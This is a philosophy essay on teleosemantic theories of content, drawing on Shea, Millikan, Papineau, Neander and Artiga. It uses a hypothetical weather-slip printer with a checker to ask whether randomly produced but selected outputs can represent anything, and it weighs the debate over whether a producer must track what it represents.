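Shea illustrates the definitions with a toy machine that moves along a line. An internal setting determines which point it heads for. The machine registers its position, compares it with the setting, and drives until the difference is zero, so it returns to the same point whenever someone pushes it away. Suppose the setting changes at random from time to time, and there is a power source at one point, T. Eventually the machine stops at T by chance and recharges, which locks the setting. From then on it heads for T from wherever it is. Reaching T has become a task function, and stopping somewhere else because of noise in the circuits is a failure.

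This machine is the closest case in this literature to a random producer with a checker, though its checker is only a power source. The setting arose by chance, like a random slip, and it persists because of what it led to. One successful recharge is enough to give the setting a function, because it changes what the machine does afterwards. The woman in version 2 doesn't give the circuit a function, however many slips she checks, because her checking never changes the circuit. The first recharge is lucky, but it is not an accidental benefit in Shea's sense, since the machine's design explains why it keeps its setting whenever it recharges.

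Version 4 of the printer does not meet this standard. Feedback has stabilized its printing of "It is raining", but the printer responds to no input and prints the same slip in all weathers, like the ball in the crater. Version 5 responds to two barometer readings and prints a slip that fits the weather on 80% of days, so it has a modest claim to a task function. The printer and the woman together have a much stronger claim, because they deliver a fitting slip in all four kinds of weather. They meet the second condition if a club has kept the hut open because its slips were true, or if someone set it up to provide true slips.

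Version 5 may not learn, because a person turns its dials, and tuning a machine for a purpose is arguably designing it. Even then, the printer would have a task function through the design half of the second condition. But Shea points out that design functions depend on a designer's thoughts, so they cannot explain where original content comes from. An automatic supervisor, like the power source, would not raise this problem.

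### What the selection was for

Knowing that a setting has a function doesn't tell us what that function is. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober described a child's toy with several levels, each with smaller holes than the one above. Shaking it sorts the balls inside by size, and only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls are all green, and no others are. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size is what lets them through. If someone painted the small balls red, they would still reach the bottom.

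The standard test case is a frog. When something small and dark moves across its field of vision, a state in its brain makes it shoot out its tongue. In the wild the thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine what this mechanism is for. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies were small dark moving things and all small dark moving things were flies. Then snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. Yet the frog makes a mistake in snapping at a pellet if the mechanism is for detecting flies, but not if it is for detecting small dark moving things.

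The problem remains even when the two properties sometimes come apart. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, imagines a creature called Democritus that grabs and eats anything orange and round, which usually turns out to be a peach. Some invented figures show the difficulty. Let an orange round thing be within reach on 10% of occasions, and let 80% of these things be peaches. A peach is worth 10 units of fitness and anything else costs 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, and all peaches are orange and round. Described as a detector of orange round things, the mechanism contributes on average

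0.10 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1) = 0.78.

Described as a detector of peaches, it has hits on 8% of occasions and false alarms on 2%, so it contributes

0.08 × 10 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.78.

Both descriptions apply to the same events, so the effect of those events on survival cannot favour one description over the other. Under the "orange and round" description, the mechanism is always right when it fires. Under the "peach" description, it is right only 80% of the time, but a correct firing helps survival more on average.

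### Three replies to Fodor

One reply, based on Sober's distinction, is that selection for a property depends on that property's effects, and two properties that always occur together can still have different effects, as size and colour do in the toy. Fodor pressed the objection with properties that go together by a law of nature, such as having a heart and having a kidney. But hearts and kidneys do different things, so selection can act on one and not the other. Being triangular and being three-sided are harder to separate, but if nothing could respond to one without responding to the other, they may be a single property under two names.

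This reply rules out the toy's colour and the heart's thumping, but it does not settle the frog's case. Both candidates played a causal role there, because ancestral frogs got food by responding to small dark moving things. Neander gives the similar example of a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can climb to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and so has more young. All of these effects helped the gene spread. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes such candidates as a series linked by "in order to": the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food.

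Neander's own reply is that the function depends on what the producer is sensitive to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so its function is to respond to small dark moving things. A critic could object that the system really responds to a pattern of light on the retina. Neander answers that it responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Bergman reports that many philosophers find this answer inadequate. A rival approach bases the function on what the tongue-snapping system needs, which again suggests that the function is to respond to flies or food.

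Some philosophers accept that there is no single right answer. Papineau has held that content is indeterminate in creatures without distinct beliefs and desires, and Daniel Dennett finds such indeterminacy harmless. Bergman compares it to the vagueness of "bald", which is meaningful even though some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Bergman adds that theorists cannot even agree on what the right answer for the frog would look like, and that the best explanation for this is that there isn't one. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, objects that many states in the human brain would then lack determinate content too, which fits badly with cognitive science.

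Under the third reply, a checked output could still have a function, even if nothing settles which of a few related functions it is. The frog's mechanism may have no single function among detecting small dark moving things, detecting flies and detecting food. But detecting pellets is not a candidate, because pellets played no part in the mechanism's history.

### A checker with concepts of its own

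Unlike a sieve or natural selection, the printer's supervisor has opinions, and her opinions about the weather can make the function more determinate. In version 5, rain and low pressure always occur together, so the record of rewarded slips cannot show which of them the selection depended on. But the supervisor never sees the barometer. She looks at the valley and judges whether it is raining, so she would still have turned up the "raining" dial if rain had fallen at high pressure. The selection of that setting therefore depended on rain rather than low pressure.

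The answer is different on an account based on the producer's sensitivity, because the printer responds only to air pressure. So the supervisor's concepts determine what the reward was for, but they do not change what the printer can detect.

Artiga distinguishes two sources of indeterminacy, and a checker with concepts affects them differently. *Vertical* indeterminacy concerns several properties of the same thing, such as a mosquito's being small, nutritious and not poisonous. The supervisor can greatly reduce it by rewarding a slip for matching rain and not for matching waterproof weather, even if the two always coincide. The keeper who only asks walkers how they fared cannot do this. *Horizontal* indeterminacy concerns several stages along one causal chain, such as the mosquito and the light it reflects. The supervisor increases it because she adds a stage to the chain. Rain affects what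 she sees, which affects what she believes, and her belief moves the dial.

As long as the checker's beliefs are mostly right, the extra stage does little harm. Suppose her errors are random, and she approves 90% of true slips and 10% of false ones. A true slip is still nine times as likely to earn a reward as a false one, so which settings survive still depends on truth. Systematic errors are more of a problem. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. The function of the clapping is to make the parent smile, and how good the clapping is matters only as far as it affects the smile.

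Suppose the supervisor of version 5 always mistakes fog for rain. At the low reading nothing changes, because it is always raining and she always approves "It is raining". At the high reading, snow, sun and fog are equally common. She now approves "It is raining" on foggy days and never approves "It is foggy in the valley". The "foggy" dial falls to zero, and she approves each of the other three slips a third of the time. If the printer uses those three equally often, only about 77% of all slips are true, but she still approves 80% of them, as before, so she sees no sign of a problem.

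The printer now prints "It is raining" from two dials with different histories. The low-reading dial is turned up because its slips were true and she could see that they were. The high-reading dial is turned up only because of her mistakes, and none of its slips has been true. By Papineau's formula, its function cannot be to produce true slips, because its selection depended on the slips matching what she believed or, described another way, matching fog, and never on their truth.

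The supervisor would object that she wanted true slips all along. If her intention counts as design, the high-reading dial has two conflicting functions. Shea's definitions allow for this, since a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a new function that works against its survival. Garson also accepts such conflicts, and gives the example of a reward system that evolved to pursue food and sex but comes to pursue cocaine. Every time the dial prints "It is raining" in fog, it fails at the function the supervisor intended but performs the one it got from the history that kept it turned up.

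## Reading content off what the consumer needs

A heart has a function and can fail at it, but a heartbeat is not about anything and cannot be true or false, so content requires more than a function. Consumer-based teleosemantics, which Millikan founded and Papineau defends, holds that a state has content because one system produces it for another, the consumer, to act on, and that what the state is about depends on what the consumer needs. Because the theory starts from needs rather than causes, it is the version of teleosemantics most favourable to outputs that do not track what they describe.

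### Three clauses

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, condenses the standard version into a definition. A state of type R has content C if and only if

1. Rs pass between a producer and a consumer that cooperate by means of a range of such states, and one can describe this arrangement without mentioning meaning;
2. the producer has the function of producing R when C obtains; and
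3. C is the success condition, specific to R, of what the consumer does in response to R. In other words, C explains why such responses worked in the past.

Most teleosemanticists hold that the clauses are necessary and sufficient for content. Some hold only that they are sufficient, in which case an output that fails one of them could still get content in another way.

Among vervet monkeys, the producer is the monkey that calls and the consumer is the monkey that hears the call. The success condition of looking up is that an eagle is near, since otherwise the monkey wastes a moment. Running into a tree has helped when there was a leopard, and looking down has helped when there was a snake. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A monkey's visual system may produce a brain state that its motor system uses to guide the same movements, and that state then has the same content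 as the call.

This also stops the regress in which thoughts get their content from further thoughts. According to Papineau, the consumer interprets the signal just by acting in a way that suits some condition, which doesn't require another thought with the same content.

Papineau argues that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is there to produce. He uses this to explain why signals don't all mean something like "this will help you have offspring", even though that is what evolved behaviour ultimately achieves. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Pumping also helps to deliver oxygen, but that isn't the heart's specific function, because a failure to deliver oxygen may be the fault of the lungs. Similarly, a desire for water has fulfilled its function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach makes the water useless.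 A thought that guides drinking is therefore about water and not about any later effect of drinking it. Papineau once thought that the content of the frog's signal was indeterminate, but now uses this idea to argue that it represents a flying insect.

### Normal conditions

When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Hiding takes time and energy, and it has helped them only when there was danger. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) says that a splash represents danger at the place and time of the splash.

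But the beavers' past escapes depended on working legs and somewhere to hide, as well as on danger. Millikan handles this with what she calls a *Normal explanation*, which Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* describes as an explanation of how things of some type have historically performed their function. The circumstances it has to include are Normal conditions. For the heart, these include a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A complete explanation would also include the source of the oxygen and even the constancy of gravity. Content depends on the *least detailed* Normal explanation of the consumer's success, which for the beavers includes danger but not gravity.

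Artiga also applies this to an animal that responds to one thing but needs to know about another. Red-backed salamanders forage less when the water around them carries certain odours, which usually come from predators such as garter snakes. The smell triggers an internal signal, but foraging less has helped only when a predator was nearby. The signal therefore represents a predator, not a smell. By the same reasoning, if the dials in version 5 of the printer had been adjusted according to how walkers fared, its "raining" slip would be about rain, not air pressure, because rain makes waterproofs worth carrying.

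Normal conditions need not be usual. The presence of an egg is a Normal condition for a sperm cell because an egg was present whenever a sperm cell performed its function, yet hardly any sperm cells ever meet one. More generally, Millikan says in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that selection kept biological mechanisms because they worked better than their competitors, even if they did not always work.

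A signal can therefore be false most of the time and still have its content. Suppose that looking up lowers a vervet's fitness by 1 unit, but preserves 200 units when there is an eagle. If 95 of every 100 eagle calls are false alarms, a monkey that responds to all of them loses 100 units and preserves 5 × 200 = 1,000. All of the benefit comes from the five true calls. The false ones don't help explain why monkeys respond, so they don't affect what the call means. Papineau uses a similar case but doesn't claim that real vervets are wrong so often.

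Clause 3 requires past successes, so a signal cannot always have been false. It can become false on every occasion if the environment changes, but Mendelovici argues that this would not last. If the signal is still useful, selection will now preserve it because of some other condition, which becomes its new content and makes it true again. Mendelovici counts this as a fault in the theory, because a theory of content shouldn't rule out consistently useful falsehoods in advance. Our colour experiences might be an example, if nothing is really coloured. Artiga agrees that teleosemantics excludes such cases but denies that this is a problem.

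The dispute matters for the misled supervisor in the previous section, whose errors turned up a dial that prints "It is raining" only on dry days. If the dial's history alone determines what its printed slips mean, they cannot be false reports of rain, because none of them ever succeeded by matching rain.

### Lucky successes and useful falsehoods

Even if content is a success condition, a false belief can lead to success. In Kingsbury's example, someone wrongly expects rain and takes an umbrella, which then keeps off the spray from a burst water pipe. The false belief helped to satisfy the desire to stay dry. Kingsbury concludes that if the function of a belief is to help satisfy desires, a belief can perform that function without being true.

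Papineau discusses a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream it believes has water. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. Papineau replies that the monkey's thirst mechanism achieved its end, but the belief failed at its own specific function of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Mendelovici borrows an example from Millikan with the same structure. A chameleon fails to match its background and stands out so badly that a passer-by takes pity on it and moves it to a surface it does match. The chameleon gets the result that selection favoured, but not in the way that past chameleons achieved it. The Normal explanation excludes these successes because they do not resemble the ones that kept the mechanism in existence.

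Beliefs that are useful *because* they are false need another answer. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that most people overestimate their social standing, and that this has a biological purpose because it keeps them enterprising. The belief has this effect precisely when it is false. Papineau answers that the belief has two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and cooling. Only one function, guiding action towards what the person currently wants, determines content, and the belief has to be true to perform it. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for the $100 prize because she has an inflated opinion of herself will not win.

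On the consumer theory, an output that survives because people like it does not get a truth condition from being liked. Its readers also have to use it for something that goes better in some circumstances than in others. Suppose a hotel keeps a printer because its "It is sunny" slips cheer up guests who never go outside. Cheering up guests is a function of the slips, but they do it equally well in any weather, so no state of the weather is their success condition.

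### Outputs that nobody has produced before

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance to the vertical corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the number of waggles to its distance. Artiga considers bee dance no. 879, which perhaps no bee has performed before. Clauses 2 and 3, taken literally, fail for this dance because there were no earlier dances of its type that could have been useful. Yet it seems to have content just as the other dances do.

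The usual reply is that selection favoured a mechanism that produces a range of dances and a rule that matches them to a range of locations, rather than each dance separately. Each dance then has a "derived function" (Millikan 1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*). A dance at 84° to the vertical has the function of sending bees off at 84° to the sun, even if no bee has danced at that angle before.

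Some rules do not extend to new cases. *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea 2013) uses simplified figures to compare two ways bees might have responded to dances.

| Waggles | Distance flown, systematic rule | Distance flown, arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Under the systematic rule, the distance is 300 m divided by the number of waggles. If a single mechanism in the bees follows this rule, the first dance ever to have six waggles means nectar at 50 m. Bees with the arbitrary list could have survived just as well, as long as the dancers used the same list, and the five dances would then have had the meanings on that list. But the list assigns no meaning to six waggles. A system with two systematic rules can also combine them in new ways. For example, a dance can mean nectar at 84°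 and 300 m even if bees have only ever danced for that direction and that distance separately.

Millikan sometimes writes as if the existence of a mapping between signals and the world were the basis of content. Shea objects that mappings are too plentiful for that. Five dances can be paired one to one with five distances in 120 ways, and all 120 mappings exist, whatever bees do. How the bees respond and where the nectar was when their responses succeeded together single out one mapping. For the same reason, finding a code under which random slips all match the weather doesn't show that the slips are true. Such a code always exists, but it has no bearing on what the slips mean unless some consumer's responses have depended on it.

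Papineau applies the same reasoning to human thought. He doubts that anyone had thought "old tables make good toothpicks" before he wrote it down. The thought still has a truth condition, which it gets from the system that builds complex thoughts out of simpler concepts, and those concepts may get their functions through learning. The consumer theory has a firmer account of new bee dances than of new sentences, though. Shea points out that each aspect of a dance has its own truth condition. Three waggles, for example, mean that nectar is 100 m away, whatever direction the bee dances in. "Is tall" is meaningful but is neither true nor false until it joins a subject, and Shea finds it less clear how derived functions apply to parts of this kind.

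Which cases a selected rule covers depends on what follows from the design. Millikan remarks that her digestive system was designed to digest french fries and chocolate mousse, although no ancestor's survival depended on either. Dennett had described a chess computer that always brings its queen out early, although its program contains no such instruction. In Millikan's view, the computer was designed to do this if the behavior follows logically from its design, but not if the design merely happens to cause it.

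The printer can produce a new sentence in either way. Its circuit picks from a list of four slips and has no rule for combining words. If a jam runs two slips together to read "It is snowing in the valley", the result is good English but only a by-product. Suppose instead that the circuit picks a weather word and a place name at random, a checker compares each slip with the view, and the hut has survived because its slips fitted. The first slip to read "It is snowing at the lake" would then have content. The circuit needs no rule because the checker applies one when she compares the words with the place. But her rule comes from English, so this doesn't settle whether the content is original.

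### Success semantics

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that some simple beliefs get their content from the conditions under which actions succeed. His example was a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar, where the chicken's actions are useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous (quoted in Nanay 2012, *Success semantics*). Ramsey proposed that any set of actions for which *p* is necessary and sufficient for usefulness could count as a belief that *p*. J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. In Whyte's principle, the truth condition of a belief is whatever guarantees that the action the belief and a desire would together cause will fulfil that desire.

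Success semantics and consumer-based teleosemantics both explain a state's content by its effects instead of its causes. Both also hold that content matters because the truth of a belief helps explain success. In Papineau's example, a fisherman's belief that there are lobsters in a bay leads him to put his traps there and, if it is true, to catch lobsters. The theories differ over the role of history, since for Papineau the ends that matter are effects that selection favoured. Defenders of success semantics reply that the pattern connecting belief, action and result exists today, however it arose, which makes their theory attractive for producers with no history of selection. Critics charge that both theories make it circular to explain success by truth, and some philosophers have responded by adding a tracking requirement.

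Whyte's principle uses the content of desires to explain the content of beliefs, so it needs a separate account of what desires are for. Whyte proposed that the most basic desires are for whatever makes them go away while reinforcing the behaviour that led to that outcome. This is much like the feedback that sets the printer's dials, but it relies on current tendencies and does not need a past.

Nanay discusses two objections to Whyte's principle. The first is that actions depend on many beliefs. Even if I am right that there are cookies in the cupboard, I will not get any if I am wrong about where the cupboard is. The standard reply is that the belief about cookies combines with different beliefs in different actions, and its content is the condition that contributes to success in all of them. The second objection is that I may fail even if all my beliefs are true, because the cupboard may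 be locked. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, and that if this belief is true too, the action succeeds.

Nanay answers with a dilemma. If this extra belief is whatever a person needs to be willing to act, its truth does not guarantee success, because people often act when they think they have only a chance of success. If it is defined as the belief whose truth guarantees success, Whyte's principle becomes true but uninformative.

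Nanay's own version is more modest. It applies only to the mental states that guide an action directly, such as those that represent an apple's position, size and weight when someone reaches for it. Getting these right does not guarantee success, because the apple might explode, but it makes success more likely:

P(success | the state is correct) > P(success | the state is incorrect).

Nanay requires this to hold whatever else is going on in the person's mind. González de Prado (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that unnoticed obstacles defeat this version too. Even if Nanay is right, the restriction excludes beliefs such as the belief that it is raining, which does not guide the hand in this way. Ramsey had also set aside beliefs that people put into words. The most cautious form of success semantics therefore applies least to anything like a printed report.

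### A farmer, a crow and a random printer

A farmer lives behind the ridge and can't see the part of the valley where hay is drying. Every afternoon he takes a slip from the printer's tray. If it reads "It is raining", he drives down and brings in the hay. If the valley is dry, he has interrupted the drying for nothing.

Success semantics applies most directly to the belief the farmer forms when he reads the slip. Together with his desire for dry hay, that belief makes him bring the hay in, which succeeds if it is raining. Bringing it in would also succeed in snow, but the belief leads him to leave his snow chains at home too, and both actions succeed only in rain. So he believes it is raining. He would have the same belief on his first day as after twenty years, and whether the slip came from a checker at the window or from an unchecked random circuit.

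The objections apply to the farmer too. If the barn roof leaks, even a true belief will not keep the hay dry. The word "specific" in clause 3 gives teleosemantics a partial answer, because a sound roof helps the farmer whenever he stores anything, while rain matters to this particular response. Another difficulty arises if he knows that the printer is unreliable and only half believes what it prints. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* describes Ida, who gives a proposition a 50% chance and takes a free bet that pays $500 if it is false. Her action succeeds if what she half believes is false. Defenders reply that the content of a partial belief depends on what she would do if she believed it fully, but the paper challenges this reply.

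Papineau mentions theories of signalling, associated with David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, on which a signal is true in the circumstances where the receiver's response satisfies the receiver's ends. If that were the only requirement, even a random, unchecked slip would mean rain once the farmer began to act on it. So would a crow landing on his gate, if he started bringing in the hay whenever he saw one there. Lewis's own theory concerns conventions, so it would exclude the crow, which is not a party to any. Without some such restriction, a consumer could give content to anything just by responding to it.

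Consumer-based teleosemantics avoids this result through clause 2. The farmer's belief may well be about rain, because learning and evolution shaped the mechanisms that produce and use it. But nothing selected the crow's landings or the random circuit's slips for what they did for farmers. Even if the circuit printed "It is raining" on a wet day and saved the whole harvest, the slip would have no original content. Artiga describes the connection missing from these cases in a note. The producer and consumer must have evolved together, so that the consumer's presence and proper functioning are a Normal condition for the producer's doing its job. Millikan likewise accepts that many states that influence behaviour have no content.

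Suppose every farm in a district has a hut containing a printer that prints slips at random and a mechanical checker. The checker is a flap on a cord that shrinks when rain wets it, and a "raining" slip can pass the flap only while the cord is short. Farms that lose too much hay go out of business. New farms copy the hut from surviving farms, along with the habit of bringing in the hay when a "raining" slip comes out, without anyone understanding how the hut works. After some generations, the huts and the habit exist because together they have kept hay dry. A "raining" slip then means that it is raining, although the printer produced it at random.

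The words on the slip make no difference to this content. If the copied habit had been to bring in the hay in response to slips with a squiggle, or slips that read "It is sunny", those slips would have meant rain. Millikan would add that the slips also mean "bring in the hay", since she holds that simple signals both describe and direct. For example, a hen's food call means both that there is food and that her chicks should come and eat it. Artiga objects that adding this claim to the core of the theory gives every representation both kinds of content, and that teleosemanticists should not accept this.

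Suppose the cord snaps one morning and the flap hangs open. Slips now fall into the tray at random, so the hut no longer tracks the weather, but it still has the function of delivering "It is raining" when it rains. A "raining" slip that falls that day still has its usual content, and it is false if the sun is shining. A slip from a random printer that somebody put up last week may look the same, but it isn't false, because it never had the function of matching anything.

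| Source of the farmer's cue | Has the function of matching rain | Tracks rain | Original content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow that lands on the gate whenever it rains | No | Yes | None |
| New random printer, unchecked | No | No | None |
| Inherited hut, cord intact | Yes | Yes | That it is raining |
| Inherited hut, cord broken today | Yes | Not today | That it is raining, true or false |

Unlike the inherited hut, which tracked rain for generations before the cord broke, the cabinet of engraved plates in the previous section has never tracked anything. Even so, the keeper selected its "raining" plates for copying on days when it rained. On Papineau's formulation, the producer's function follows from what the consumer needs. Rain is the condition in which taking waterproofs is useful, so the cabinet's function is to produce the slip when it rains, and the slip means rain.

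A stricter reading of clause 2 gives the opposite result. Selection can favour producing a slip *when* it rains only if some producers have timed their slips better than others, and no plate ever timed its slips better than another. The keeper's copying favoured printing "It is raining" often. On this reading, it is not the cabinet's function to match the weather, and its slips fail clause 2 even though rain explains every success they have had. The three clauses as Artiga states them fit either reading.

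## Deciding whether the producer must track what it represents

The cabinet of engraved plates has never tracked rain, and the three clauses of consumer-based teleosemantics leave open whether its slips can mean rain. Some philosophers would rule such cases out with an *input condition*, which requires that a representation carry, or have carried, information about what it represents. Millikan and Papineau do not impose one. Both sides accept that signals usually carried information while selection favoured them. When honeybees evolved their dance, for example, the dances surely correlated with where the nectar was. Shea, who supports an input condition, says the two sides disagree about whether such correlations help determine content.

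### Selection needs something to work on

Dretske's later theory starts from how animals learn. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut to an animal's right. The light puts the animal's brain into a state R, which at first has no effect on its movements. Then the animal happens to reach right while in that state and gets the peanut. The reward strengthens the connection between R and reaching right, and soon R causes that movement every time. Dretske would say that learning has *recruited* R. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Rs represent a condition C if and only if they were recruited for indicating C and for causing a particular movement.

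On this theory, a state carries information before it has content. R indicated the peanut before the animal learned anything, and learning then put R to use. Selection in general can favour hearts for pumping blood only if some hearts have pumped blood, and a brain state for indicating peanuts only if some such states have indicated them.

Indication, like information in Dretske's earlier work, requires that C be certain given R and particular background conditions. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates a visitor. It would no longer do so if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them. So R cannot occur without C while recruitment lasts, and Fodor questioned whether this condition is met often enough. Selection doesn't require R to be this reliable. Shea notes in a review of Millikan's work that failing to avoid a predator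 is so harmful that it is beneficial to act on signs that only raise the probability that one is present.

Neander requires causation instead of certainty. Her main example is the toad, whose T5.2 brain cells fire when something worm-shaped moves into view and so trigger hunting. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, explains that on Neander's theory a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of "being produced in response to". A state can therefore represent only what can cause it. T5.2 cells also fire at the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which toads find distasteful. As with the frog, Neander concludes that the cells represent what they respond to, which is something wormy rather than prey.

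Collier proposes replacing "being produced in response to" in Neander's formula with "covarying with". The toad's T5.2 cells then represent both a wormy shape and prey, and Collier argues that we need the prey content to explain why the toad hunts. Version 5 of the printer responds only to air pressure, so on Neander's formula its "raining" slip can only be about low pressure, while on Collier's it can also be about rain. Both formulas still require the producer to track what it represents. Collier imagines toads that flick their tongues at random in a place where there is always prey. Their behaviour is appropriate, but Collier says we would not credit them with representing prey.

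### Can tracking be a function?

A device's function is an effect it has, but whether it tracks something depends on what causes its output, so it is not obvious that anything can have the function of tracking. *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology* (Martínez 2010) quotes Millikan's objection to Dretske that a device with this function "would have to effect that certain statistics should hold". Millikan's own visual system, for instance, cannot have the job of ensuring that other people's visual systems signal red only when something red is there.

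Neander answers that a function can be to do one thing in response to another. The iris, for example, has the function of narrowing the pupil in response to bright light. A toad's visual system can respond to the worm in front of it without having to produce any statistical pattern across toads in general. This seems a good defense of Neander's causal theory, but it helps Collier less, because covariation is statistical. Martínez prefers to accept that functions are effects and still let a theory of content use the history of inputs.

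A theory based only on needs may also assign contents far beyond anything the producer can detect. *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013) mentions Paul Pietroski's example of a creature that responds to the light of dawn. On Millikan's theory, the resulting state means that there are no predators in that direction. Millikan replies that people often represent things that cannot have caused their thoughts, such as future events. She adds that the example sounds odd partly because it credits the whole creature with a content that belongs to one of its subsystems. The creature's state correlates with the absence of predators, so a condition that required only correlation would allow the same content. The example therefore counts against Millikan only if a representation must be caused by what it represents.

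### The circularity argument

John goes to the fridge and gets a beer, and part of the explanation is that he truly believed there was beer in the fridge. In 1996 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that theories that define content by success undermine explanations of this kind. Shea developed the objection in *Consumers need information* (2007). Artiga sets it out in steps, which in slightly simpler words are:

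1. Standard teleosemantics explains having a true belief by the successful behaviour that such beliefs prompt.
2. If successful behaviour explains true belief, true belief cannot explain successful behaviour.
3. So, according to standard teleosemantics, true belief cannot explain successful behaviour.
4. But true belief does help to explain successful behaviour.
5. So standard teleosemantics is false.

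Explaining success by true belief is usually compared to Molière's joke about a doctor who says that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep. Shea grants that citing a true belief tells us something, for instance that John didn't get his beer by luck or because somebody handed it to him. But he considers this a thin explanation, because it places John's success in a pattern without saying why true beliefs lead to success.

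Shea's remedy is to define content partly by something other than success. If "pain" just meant whatever makes people avoid things, pain could not explain avoidance. If pain is also what bodily damage causes, we can identify it independently of the avoidance and then use it as an explanation. In Shea's theory, *infotel-semantics*, information plays the part of the bodily damage. A representation of type R has content C if

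- (a) R meets the first clause of the standard definition, which requires a producer and a consumer that cooperate by means of a range of states, and every state in the range also meets conditions (b) to (d);
- (b) Rs carry the correlational information that C obtains;
- (c) an evolutionary explanation of why the system exists today refers to Rs having carried information about C; and
- (d) C is the success condition specific to R, as in the standard definition.

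Rs carry the correlational information that C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time,

chance(C | R is tokened) > chance(C | R is not tokened),

where tokening R means producing an instance of it. The formula needs a region because correlations are often local. Birds' alarm calls in cities tend to go with cats, while members of the same species in the countryside call more often at sparrowhawks. The common reason excludes flukes.

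### Which steps hold

Artiga's best reply is to step 2. Biologists call a trait adaptive if it is useful now, and an adaptation if it evolved because it was useful in the past. Elephants' tusks are probably an adaptation, but they are no longer adaptive, because people kill elephants for ivory. Calling a trait adaptive cannot explain why it helps its owner today, since that is what the word means. Calling it an adaptation is not circular in this way. Content in standard teleosemantics resembles an adaptation because it depends only on the past. A beaver's splash means danger because taking cover from danger helped beavers in the past, which leaves open whether it will help them today.

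To call today's splash true is to say that it means danger and, separately, that there is danger. The danger is not defined by anyone's success, and it helps explain why the beavers were better off under cover. So step 2 fails when the success that determines content is past and the success to be explained is present. Shea anticipated this reply and objected that the link with the past only places today's success in the same pattern as earlier ones. That may make the explanation shallow, but it does not make it circular.

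Artiga's two other replies are less convincing. The first is that content depends on much besides success, including a producer and a consumer that evolved together and have functions. But these functions also come from past success. Artiga himself says that Shea can't use clause (c) to escape the circle, because the clause makes information matter only through its role in selection. By that standard, the functions of producer and consumer don't help either. The second reply is that bees can perform dances that no bee has performed before, so when we call such a dance true, we say more than that an old pattern has recurred. This is correct, but it doesn't help with a system that has a few fixed signals, such as a printer with four slips.

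Millikan replies that we can explain success by truth without appealing to natural information. Suppose someone concludes from misleading evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and by chance he is. The belief does not carry information about where Dennett is, but anyone who acts on it will find him. As Ryder and colleagues report, Millikan infers that selection favoured producers for making true representations rather than for making them in a particular way. On her view, true representations usually do carry information, but carrying it is not their function.

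Artiga also argues that if standard teleosemantics were caught in the circle, infotel-semantics would not escape it. Shea's kind of information is common. Male *Photinus* fireflies fly towards the flashes of females, but a predatory firefly, *Photuris versicolor*, imitates the flashes and eats the males that come. When a male sees a flash, its brain state raises both the chance that a mate is nearby and the chance that a predator is. False representations also carry the same information as true ones, because the information belongs to the type of representation. It is hard to see how this shared information could explain why the true ones lead to success.

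This objection is right about single occasions. When a careless checker looks at the valley, a false "raining" slip carries as much information as a true one, so only the slip's truth can explain why a walker who trusted it stayed dry last Tuesday. But information does explain why the "raining" slips are right 95% of the time in a valley where it rains on only 70% of days. Shea's later book puts more weight on explaining this kind of reliability. An input condition gives a reason to expect that a representation will be true when it occurs, and it helps explain how a system does its job. Millikan's example of one lucky belief about Dennett doesn't threaten this, because it doesn't show how anyone could be right about such things regularly.

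Artiga's last objection concerns new signals. Suppose a bee performs a dance that no bee of its species has performed before, and there is no nectar where the dance indicates. Dances of that type have never correlated with nectar there, so clause (b) fails and the dance has no content, although it seems simply false. Taken literally, Shea's clauses do have this result. But the standard clauses have the same problem unless they are applied to the rule that connects dances with places. Shea could make the same repair by asking whether the angle of bees' dances in general correlates with the direction of nectar.

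The circularity argument therefore does not refute standard teleosemantics. A more modest argument for an input condition remains, based on how systems get things right. Shea admits that the condition makes little difference to prediction except in exotic cases, where the standard theory gives content to states that a system generates at random. The printer is a useful example because it is one of these cases.

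### The printer that always prints "It is raining"

Version 4 of the printer has no gauge, and feedback has turned up one of its dials until it prints "It is raining" every day. Suppose the supervisor adjusted the dials according to how walkers fared, which gives the printer the kind of history that a theory based on the consumer's needs requires. As with the plates, selection then favoured the slip because of rain, but the slip has never carried information about whether it was raining that day.

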